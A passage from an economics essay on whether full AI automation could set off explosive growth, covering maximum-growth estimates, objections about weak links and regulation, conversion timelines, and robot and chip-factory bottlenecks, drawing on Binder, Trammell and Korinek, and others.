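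Some industries would also learn more than others from the pressure of high demand. Makers of large electrical transformers still build many units to order, much as aircraft makers did in 1940, so a rush of orders could push them towards standard designs and assembly lines. But the leading chipmakers already run some of the most refined production lines in the world, so they have less left to copy from other manufacturers.

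These estimates exclude any effects of the AI itself. A bomber added nothing to output after the war, but a data centre can keep providing services to other companies and may raise their productivity. As long as those services only help people work faster, the economy still needs workers to build the next data centre, power station or chip factory. Every mobilisation described here eventually ran short of workers, although this took longer in the Soviet Union because it had so many people on farms who could move to other work.

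## Why investment could raise the growth rate once machines do the work

Heavy investment has raised growth for years or even decades at a time, but never permanently, because a country can't build more workers the way it builds more machines. If machines could do all the work, investing a higher share of income would keep the economy growing faster for as long as the country kept investing at that rate.

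### What changes when machines replace workers

Capital grows when a country invests more than it loses to wear. Let *s* be the savings rate, *v* the capital-output ratio (the value of all capital divided by yearly output) and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

*g* = *s/v* − *d*

In the United States, the ratio of capital to annual output, *v*, is about 3. With a savings rate *s* of 20% and a depreciation rate *d* of 5%, capital grows by 1.7% a year, close to the 1.8% GDP growth that the Congressional Budget Office expects. If the country doubled its savings rate to 40%, capital would at first grow by 8.3% a year.

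In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, this faster growth fades because the same workers have to run more and more machines. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, so *v* rises. When *v* reaches 6, growth is back to 1.7%, the pace that technology sets, but the country still produces more than it would have. Long-run output per worker is proportional to *v* raised to the power *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If *a* is one third, the power is one half, so doubling *v* raises output per worker by 41%.

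Under full automation, machines could do all the work that production needs. *v* would then not rise, because each new factory would come with its own robot workers and be as productive as the last. Growth would stay at 8.3%, and output would double about every eight years instead of every 42. After 50 years, the higher savings rate would have raised output by at most 41% in Solow's economy and 28-fold in the automated one.

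In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that growth speeds up dramatically in almost any standard model once capital can replace labour in this way. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, although wages may rise or fall. Consumption may grow much more slowly than capital. In one of their examples, machines can build more machines, but consumer goods and services still need people. If capital's share of income in the consumer industries is one third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, or 2.8% a year when capital grows by 8.3%.

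The result depends heavily on what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They calculate that if an AI system that does one person's job costs $15,000, a savings rate of about 20% is enough for explosive growth, even with no new technology. At $150,000, people would have to save everything they produced for explosive growth to occur. The $15,000 figure comes from an uncertain estimate of the human brain's computing power and leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

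### How fast an economy could copy itself

A single capital-output ratio combines capital as different as lathes and shopping centres. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, separates them in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) using the US government's input-output tables. These record what each industry buys from every other, such as how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

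Binder uses these tables to find the maximum growth rate (also called the von Neumann growth rate), which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Suppose that making one machine a year takes two existing machines, one to shape the parts and one to produce the steel. If no machines wear out, the stock grows by 50% a year.

Binder does the same for 398 industries at once:

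*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. None of the output goes to households or exports. Matrix algebra then gives the one mix of industries that lets them all keep growing at the same maximum rate.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
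|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Construction, machinery and metals dominate because new capital consists mainly of buildings and machines, which contain a lot of metal. Restaurants and film studios matter only for what other industries buy from them. The shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal. Today's economy is so far from this mix that converting it would take several years.

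If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year. This rate compounds continuously, so output would grow by 84% over a year and double in 1.1 years (0.693 divided by the rate). The simple formula gives only 28% a year, even if people save everything. Binder's economy probably grows faster largely because it does not build houses and shopping centres, which need a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly output.

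Coarser data for 18 rich countries give similar results. Binder leaves out Britain and Ireland, where the figures look unreliable. The other 16 average 0.54 a year, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### What robots, mines and building times take away

Binder's main corrections start from emergency utilisation, in which plants run day and night, as in wartime, and stop only for needs such as maintenance. Each row below adds a correction to those above it.

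| Correction | Maximum growth rate | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 9.8 months |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 120% | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 101% | 11.9 months |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 80% | 14.1 months |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. Binder also assumes that a server with eight AI chips can do the mental work of about 130 people. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, the annual growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the economy takes 18 months to double. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase may not be the worst case.

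In the third row, mines, oil wells and gas wells need twice as much capital for each unit of output. Metals make little difference, since even a large rise in mining costs is small compared with the whole economy. Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest.

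Binder's correction for energy looks too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. He estimates that, at the costs expected for 2030, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 if solar panels and batteries supplied all the power, or to 0.50 if nuclear plants did. Output would then take 17 to 18 months to double, even without construction lags. The final figure of 0.59 therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of coal and gas.

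A **construction lag** is the time between paying for new capital and having it produce. A fast-growing economy loses a lot by waiting, because the same materials could have been producing elsewhere in the meantime. At a growth rate *g*, a wait of *t* years multiplies the capital that a building ties up by *e* to the power *gt*. If *g* is 0.59 a year, a six-month wait increases that capital by about a third.

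Binder assumes a lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders buy materials throughout construction, so an average lag of six months means construction takes about a year. If every building took four years to build, roughly as long as a chip factory, the rate would be about 0.48 before the correction for mining and energy.

No large economy has come close to these rates. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, and American GDP grew by 18.9% in 1942. Both countries still needed people to run the new factories, so their records do not rule out faster growth without that limit. The official data on what industries buy and own are good, but the assumption about robots is weak, because nobody has yet built one that can replace workers throughout a factory, a mine and a building site. People would also consume part of the output, which would slow growth further.

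### Growth from better chips, software and methods

Binder's calculation assumes that production methods don't change. Research could make growth faster by reducing *v*, the capital needed for each dollar of output. If a better process cut *v* from 3 to 1.5, growth at a savings rate of 40% would rise from 8.3% to 21.7% a year. If research kept reducing *v*, the growth rate would keep rising.

Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Economists describe this with a ratio, *r*, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better technology could itself supply the extra research effort. Progress would then accelerate if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of technology would supply more than enough research effort for the next. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow.

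In the estimates Trammell and Korinek review, *r* is about 1/3 for the American economy as a whole, 5 for computer chips and slightly more than 1 for software. Automated research might therefore sustain an acceleration in chips and software but not in technology generally. If *r* is 1/3 and people still do the production, automating all research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

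Full automation makes it much easier for growth to accelerate, because extra output can pay for more machines as well as more research. Using nearly the same estimate of *r*, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that people can produce, including machines, raises output by more than about 60%. Standard models predict an increase of nearly 100%, unless land or some other fixed input limits output.

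The feedback is most likely to start in AI research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The number of virtual researchers would double every ten months. Several models published in 2026 are about whether these virtual researchers could keep AI progress accelerating.

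Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes AI learning to do more kinds of research task from AI doing the same tasks with less compute. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Progress in AI software can therefore keep accelerating on its own, without more chips or people, only if the returns to both kinds of improvement are above 1.

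Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw each input from its range of plausible values. That share may be too high, because the model leaves out the compute researchers need to run experiments and train new systems.

Another estimate suggests that the feedback is still too weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an index that combines AI systems' results on many tests. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it has recently been rising.

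Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up growth in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at other valuable work. But if AI does raise output, the extra income can pay for more chips, which speeds up research again.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Real output cannot be infinite, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until some limit outside the model stops it.

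Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% from better software alone, 65% from better chip technology alone and 80% from producing more chips alone. These are rough judgements, but the order makes sense because software research needs a steady supply of new ideas, whereas a chip factory can make more chips of a design that already works. Software could still accelerate first because it doesn't require building a factory.

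### Doubts that machines will do everything

Some economists who expect modest growth doubt that full automation will come soon, or at all. They may still agree that it would lead to very fast growth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that production depends on its weak links, the tasks that improve most slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

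The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero it cannot do so at all. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share *q* of GDP. If nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *q*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%, since software is about 2% of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by just under 20%. With σ at 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output, so the estimate depends heavily on σ, which economists cannot measure precisely.

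These examples also assume that the replaced workers stay idle. If all the resources that AI freed were equally useful in the remaining tasks, those tasks would get one and a half times as much of every resource, and the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be nearly 80%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the true gain in the first few years is probably between the figures in these examples and 80%.

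Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations do let workers move. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic.

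Their model therefore gives the same result as Binder's after full automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones says that growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor accepts much of this in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation could come sooner than in Jones's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

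In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if only a few tasks still needed people, production could grow for some time before those tasks limited it. He uses "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth in physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. If it did not, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

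Binder's calculation depends on whether machines can do the physical tasks needed to build more factories, including mining, construction, assembly and repair. Many other jobs that seem hard to automate, such as babysitting and law, do not affect the calculation because factories can build more factories even if people still do those jobs.

People may also keep doing some jobs themselves because they do not trust AI with them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of all tasks need human supervision and σ is one third. Even unlimited AI on the other tasks would then raise output only eightfold. If that increase took 30 years, growth would average about 7% a year, which is fast by historical standards but well short of explosive.

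Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects much less automation in the near future. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He explained in Fortune that year that he expected AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks within a decade and make them about 14% more productive, which would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a similar estimate from June 2026, in which productivity rises by 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

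Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. AI systems now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so 4.6% already looks low as a forecast of what AI could affect. The other inputs are uncertain too. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The method also works only for small changes, so it cannot describe an economy in which machines do everything.

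### Doubts about growth after full automation

Other objections accept that machines could do all the work but doubt that the economy would grow so fast.

Growth could slow later because people might not want that many goods, but limited demand would hardly matter at the start. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If production doubled every 14 months, it could grow tenfold in about four years. Limited demand would matter even less if a state wanted the extra output for weapons or more data centres.

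Shortages of particular materials seem manageable for several doublings of the economy. In an economy ten times as large, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital for each ton, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the ground more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Using all habitable land would allow six doublings, or about seven years of growth at Binder's rate.

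Land can slow growth well before it runs out, because each new machine has less of it to work with. Trammell and Korinek show that if land receives 5% of income and machines do all the work, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth would settle at 20%, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital receives a third of income. That is still extraordinary, but far below Binder's 80%. Binder's rate therefore better describes a boom than permanent growth, unless research also speeds up.

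**Regulation.** Governments could prevent full automation by requiring human doctors, lawyers or supervisors. They could also allow it but refuse permits for the mines, factories and power stations that fast growth needs. Binder thinks some country would always allow both, because the profits and military advantages would be large. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such restrictions to Britain's. From the 1780s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating and banning machinery exports. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain had given up by the 1840s.

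Given this history, regulation seems unlikely to stop explosive growth everywhere. The history is weaker evidence about any one country, because nobody could build hundreds of power stations in secret, even if they could smuggle the blueprints. A government could slow its own country's growth for a long time if its voters wanted that and did not feel threatened by a rival.

Physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose half of spending goes on manufactured goods and half on services that people provide. If the output of goods doubles in a year and services do not change, real GDP grows by about 41%. But as goods become cheap, people may spend most of their money on the services that machines cannot provide. If goods fall to 5% of spending, another doubling adds only 3.5% to GDP.

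Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that official statistics would miss explosive growth, because agencies could update their methods and have made few systematic errors in the past. But the low figure in this example would be correct, because people would place little value on still more goods. Binder avoids the problem by forecasting physical output. This is the better guide to how many weapons, power stations or data centres a state could build, but a poor guide to how much better off people would be if they mostly wanted a nurse's time or a house in a particular street.

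## How long the conversion to a self-expanding economy would take

If machines could do every job tomorrow, the American economy still could not yet grow at its maximum rate, because it makes too little machinery, metal and other goods that go into factories. After full automation, a country that mobilises to invest more would therefore mainly complete the conversion sooner, and may not grow any faster afterwards.

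### Growing an automated sector from nothing

Binder begins with a simple case. Investors build a group of factories in which machines do all the work and which reinvest everything they produce. The capital in this automated sector, *K*, grows by itself at the maximum growth rate *g*. Each year the rest of the economy also contributes a fraction *f* of its GDP, *Y*, so

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

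*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (*e*ᵍᵗ − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. With a capital-output ratio of *v*, that takes capital worth *vY*. Setting *K* equal to *vY* gives the time to the first doubling:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*f*)

The table uses a growth rate of 0.6 a year, close to the estimate that includes construction lags, and a capital-output ratio of 3.

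| Share of GDP invested each year | Comparable effort | Time to first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 12.5 years |
| 0.4% | The Manhattan Project at its peak | 10.2 years |
| 5% | An extra $1.6 trillion a year | 6.0 years |
| 13% | All American private investment in buildings, equipment and housing | 4.5 years |

The 13% is a rough upper limit. Most of the remaining economy makes consumer goods and services, which an automated factory cannot use.

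Raising investment 130-fold, from 0.1% to 13%, shortens the conversion by only about eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own reinvestment. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the sector doubles every 14 months, so a country that invests half as much reaches any given size about 14 months later. A factor of 130 is about seven doublings, or eight years.

Eight years could still decide a race. By the formula, *K* is proportional to *f*, so a country that invests 13% always has an automated sector 130 times as large as that of an equally big rival that invests 0.1%. A rival that invests 5% would also end up far behind. After two years, the leader's total output would have grown by 17% and the rival's by 6%, which might not change the military balance much. After six years, the leader would produce 3.6 times as much as at the start and the rival only twice as much.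 Even if the rival stole the leader's designs, it would still have to build the factories.

The formula assumes that the old economy stays the same size, so it underestimates how long the largest efforts would take. If 5% of capital wears out each year and the capital-output ratio is 3, replacing it takes 15% of GDP. A country that put its whole 13% into automated factories would let its old buildings and machines decay, and after four and a half years the old economy would produce about a fifth less. Total output would double only a few months later than in the table, but households would have less to consume until the automated sector began producing for them.

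A lower maximum growth rate would also delay the doubling. If the maximum were 0.45 a year, as estimated earlier for an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries, the doubling would take 5.4 years with an effort of 13% and 16 years with an effort of 0.1%. A smaller effort would be delayed more because it depends on more doublings.

### A model of 71 industries

The simple case treats all capital as interchangeable. Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing capital allows. A planner decides how much each industry produces and where new capital goes, while households keep consuming what they do today.

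Industries grow at very different speeds, so there is no single date when the whole economy doubles. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Energy output is probably the best single measure of the size of the economy, since everything else needs energy.

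Electricity output would double in 4.3 years if plants kept their present hours, or in 2.4 years at emergency utilisation, with plants running day and night. Both figures assume that new capital starts producing at once. The next table shows results with construction lags and a limit on the share of GDP that the planner may invest, all at emergency utilisation.

| Savings rate | No lag | Average lag of six months | Average lag of one year |
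|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

The most plausible combinations give four to five years. Growth then speeds up. With a savings rate of 50% and a six-month lag, the second doubling takes only 2.3 years, because by then the economy has nearly the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth.

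These figures suggest that a government could shorten the conversion most by getting plants to run around the clock, which cuts almost two years, or by reducing the average lag from a year to six months, which cuts about a year and a half. With a six-month lag, raising the savings rate from 30% to 50% cuts a year, and raising it further to 70% cuts only about two more months. A rate above 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster and consumer businesses such as restaurants cannot make machines.

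Wartime austerity would therefore be a poor tool for this purpose. China has long invested more than 40% of its GDP, so a savings rate of 50% is a stretch for a large economy but not unheard of. Consumption could even start rising in the second year, and the first doubling would still take only about 3.2 years if there were no lags. If consumption rose immediately, several industries would have nothing left to expand with, because they already sell everything they can spare to consumers.

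Scrapping existing capital for its parts would save a few months at most. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but most of it is in use, and much of the rest is housing, which can't help build a factory. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods would also make almost no difference. Converting factories did more in 1942, when it helped to multiply the output of weapons, because weapons were a small part of the economy at the start and making them did not require doubling the number of power stations.

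The conversion could feel like a shortage even if households consumed as much as before. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods. More people might work in factories during the boom, although machines would soon replace them.

The fastest way to produce a large amount of any good, whether shoes or missiles, is to expand the machine-making industries first and switch to producing that good late. A state in a military race would also worry that following this strategy would leave it, for several years, with more factories than its rival but few extra weapons.

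### What the planner knows and the country lacks

The model in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Binder and Moorhouse, 2026) starts on the day when machines can do everything. It assumes they use today's production methods, with the cost of robots and computing added. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview about the paper, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the model estimates how long the conversion would take if full automation arrives, but does not estimate when or whether it will.

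The estimate probably overstates how long the conversion would take, because it keeps production methods fixed. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that unstaffed factories could do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With short but realistic lags, these savings raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. For a country that invests 13% of GDP, the simple formula then gives a first doubling after about 3.5 years instead of 4.5.

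The estimate is too short because it assumes a single planner who knows years in advance how much steel, cable and machinery each industry will need, and who never builds a factory that has to wait for a missing part. The War Production Board struggled to plan this way for just three metals. AI would be much better at the paperwork, but competing companies would still hide information, duplicate projects and hoard scarce parts.

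The model also assumes that existing trade continues and net exports don't change, so anything extra has to come from domestic factories. Importing more machinery would help a real country, if other countries were willing to sell it while they were trying to expand too. The United States would also have to learn to make things it now buys abroad, and the model doesn't include time for that.

Turbines and transformers have waiting lists today because their manufacturers are at full capacity. The model already limits each industry to its capacity, so these waiting lists are less of a problem for the estimate than they may seem. The lags in the table cover the time to build and install new equipment. Their average of six months is short by present standards and depends on robots that can build around the clock, which would not exist in large numbers at the start.

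### AI that directs people

People would probably do much of the early work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, predicts that physical production will speed up in three stages. AI first directs human workers. Robots then take over the physical work, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, microscopic machines (nanotechnology) might copy themselves within days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines, and the case for this last stage rests mainly on a comparison with living things such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days.

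The second stage resembles Binder's automated economy, and Forethought also estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. In one method, it compares the value that American manufacturers add in a year, $2.6 trillion, with their physical capital of $5.4 trillion. At that ratio, capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because automated factories could run at night and AI would manage them better.

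Forethought expects robots to get cheaper with experience, so that their growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of their number. If it took three doublings, a fleet that at first doubled every year would double every six months after three years. Experience curves from other industries support some acceleration of this kind, but they come from decades in which people had time to redesign factories between product generations.

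The first stage could start earlier because it needs no new robots. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive through better organisation, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. These gains multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts in its summary that the increase would come within a few years.

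Data on factories don't support the threefold gain from better organisation. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could replace, including management and workers' education. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors. Closing a third of the gap would raise output by about 12%.

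The two remaining factors amount to quadrupling labour with no more machines. With Field's weight of 0.7 for labour, this raises output 2.6-fold. Including the 12% makes it about threefold.

Output could rise further if the extra workers filled night shifts, when many machines are now idle, or if AI found methods that no plant uses yet. It could also rise less, because people moving from jobs such as accounting would need time to become good at trades such as welding. A threefold gain still seems a better guess than a tenfold one. It would equal about 60 years of growth at 1.8% a year. It would also shorten the later conversion, because people directed by AI could build the first robot factories.

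### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of how fast production would grow if the robots became useful.

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 because they can now do most manual work. At that point, manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. If production sped up as much as it did in comparable industries during past emergencies, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière expect less, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and they think six to nine months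 is realistic for a factory in China if money is not a constraint.

The factories themselves would be a modest project for a large country. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Precision gears are a tighter limit. A robot's motors spin fast but with little force, so each joint uses gears called reducers to trade speed for force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The world's entire current supply would be enough to build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. Reducer makers could plausibly expand production 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand, but robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each.

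Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

Binder's model has the United States expanding about as fast as Denain and Rivière think the whole world could. In the model, the United States has about 20 million robots four years after full automation. Denain and Rivière count worldwide production and expect the fastest construction in China. If that production reached 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years and doubled again in the fourth, manufacturers worldwide would have made very roughly 12 to 22 million by then.

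They also leave out robots that help build more robots and AI that directs the work, both of which would speed up production. Neither would help much in the first year, when there would be few capable robots, but both could matter a good deal by the third or fourth year. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, 5 million robots could do the work of 20 million people, about as many as American manufacturing and construction now employ. On these figures, a shortage of robots could delay the conversion by a year or two but would be unlikely to delay it much longer.

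### Chip factories as the slowest link

Every robot needs computing power to control it, and the factories that make the most advanced chips are harder to copy than almost anything else. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes chipmaking as the most precise kind of manufacturing. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest features on chips, and each costs about $300 million. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also lists Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in the supply chain, so no country could expand the whole chain alone.

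The strongest argument that the conversion would be slow is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States. The engineer estimates that AI doing all office work at ten times human speed, combined with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% a year to only about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years.

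Much of the delay is physical. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. ASML's machines take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A silicon wafer then goes through thousands of steps over several months before anyone can test the finished chips. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, so engineers have to make real wafers, study the failures and try again. This trial and error has usually taken one to two years for leading-edge chips. AI could shorten the analysis but not the production runs between analyses. Robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repairs.

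The 14% baseline matches a forecast by the industry association SEMI, which also expects yearly spending on advanced equipment to almost double between 2024 and 2028, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. Capacity therefore grows fairly slowly even when spending rises a lot.

At the engineer's rates, chip capacity would double in a little over four years, compared with about five at 14%. Electricity would take four to five years to double in Binder's model, so chips might not delay the first doubling. They could delay the second, which would take about two years for electricity but another four for chips.

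The engineer says the figure of 20 to 30% faster growth is a guess, and it covers only the first few years. It is also based on what chipmakers plan to build for today's customers. If higher demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of chip production by 1.4, as it did for Soviet tanks, capacity would grow by about 60% a year. Chip capacity would probably grow more slowly than this at first, because chipmakers must wait two to four years for each new factory and tank makers did not. Once the new factories opened, it might grow much faster than 18%.

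In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder was sceptical and replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so planners could make up for long waits by building more chip factories. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a larger industry group in the model might hide the problem.

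Building ahead would work only on a very large scale. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year and chip factories take three years to build, capacity has to grow almost sixfold while each factory is under construction, so chipmakers would always need nearly five times their existing capacity in unfinished factories. The planner in the model could order all of those factories on the first day, but private companies that fear excess capacity would not. A purchase guarantee signed years before full automation might therefore save more time than any amount of investment after it.

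Existing chips could also run many robots. Binder assumes that controlling a robot takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one H100 could run about two. The 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho expected American companies to own by the end of 2027 could then run more than 50 million robots, if they did nothing else. That is more than twice as many as the model has after four years. But if each robot needed ten times as much computing power, the same chips could run only about 5 million. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain enough to allow either outcome.

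Another reader pointed out that older chips are much easier to mass-produce because they do not need ASML's most advanced machines. A country that could not get the best chips could run its robots on older ones, but these use more electricity for the same work, and electricity is already the slowest part of the conversion.

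## How much a country would invest, alone and against a rival

A fully automated economy could double in 14 months if people reinvested everything it produced. They would want to consume some of it, so actual growth would depend on how much consumption they were willing to put off and whether they feared another country would outgrow them.

### Without a rival

In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save to get the most value from consumption over time. If the return on capital stays constant, Ramsey's approach gives the best growth rate as

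*g* = (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*

This is Chow and colleagues' interest-rate formula solved for growth. Here *r* is the yearly return on capital, *ρ* is again people's impatience, and *η* replaces *γ* as the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *η* at 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to people once their consumption doubles. The higher *η* is, the less they gain from consuming less now to be even richer later.

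In a fully automated economy, the return on capital equals the maximum growth rate, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts at 0.59 a year with construction lags. With *ρ* at 0.10 and *η* at 1.5, the rule gives a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or 0.327 a year. Binder gives 0.32, probably because he used an unrounded return slightly below 0.59. At 0.32, output would double in about 2.2 years.

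At that rate, people reinvest about 55% of output, after replacing worn-out capital. They consume 44% less at first than people who reinvest 20%, but they are ahead after just under three years. The best share to reinvest depends a good deal on *η*. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35, with 1 the most common. If *η* were 1, people would reinvest 83% of output, and if it were 2, they would reinvest 42%.

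As in the interest-rate formula, a yearly risk of catastrophe has the same effect as impatience. The table adds the risk to *ρ* and keeps *η* at 1.5.

| Impatience plus catastrophe risk | Growth rate | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.38 | 64% | 1.8 years |
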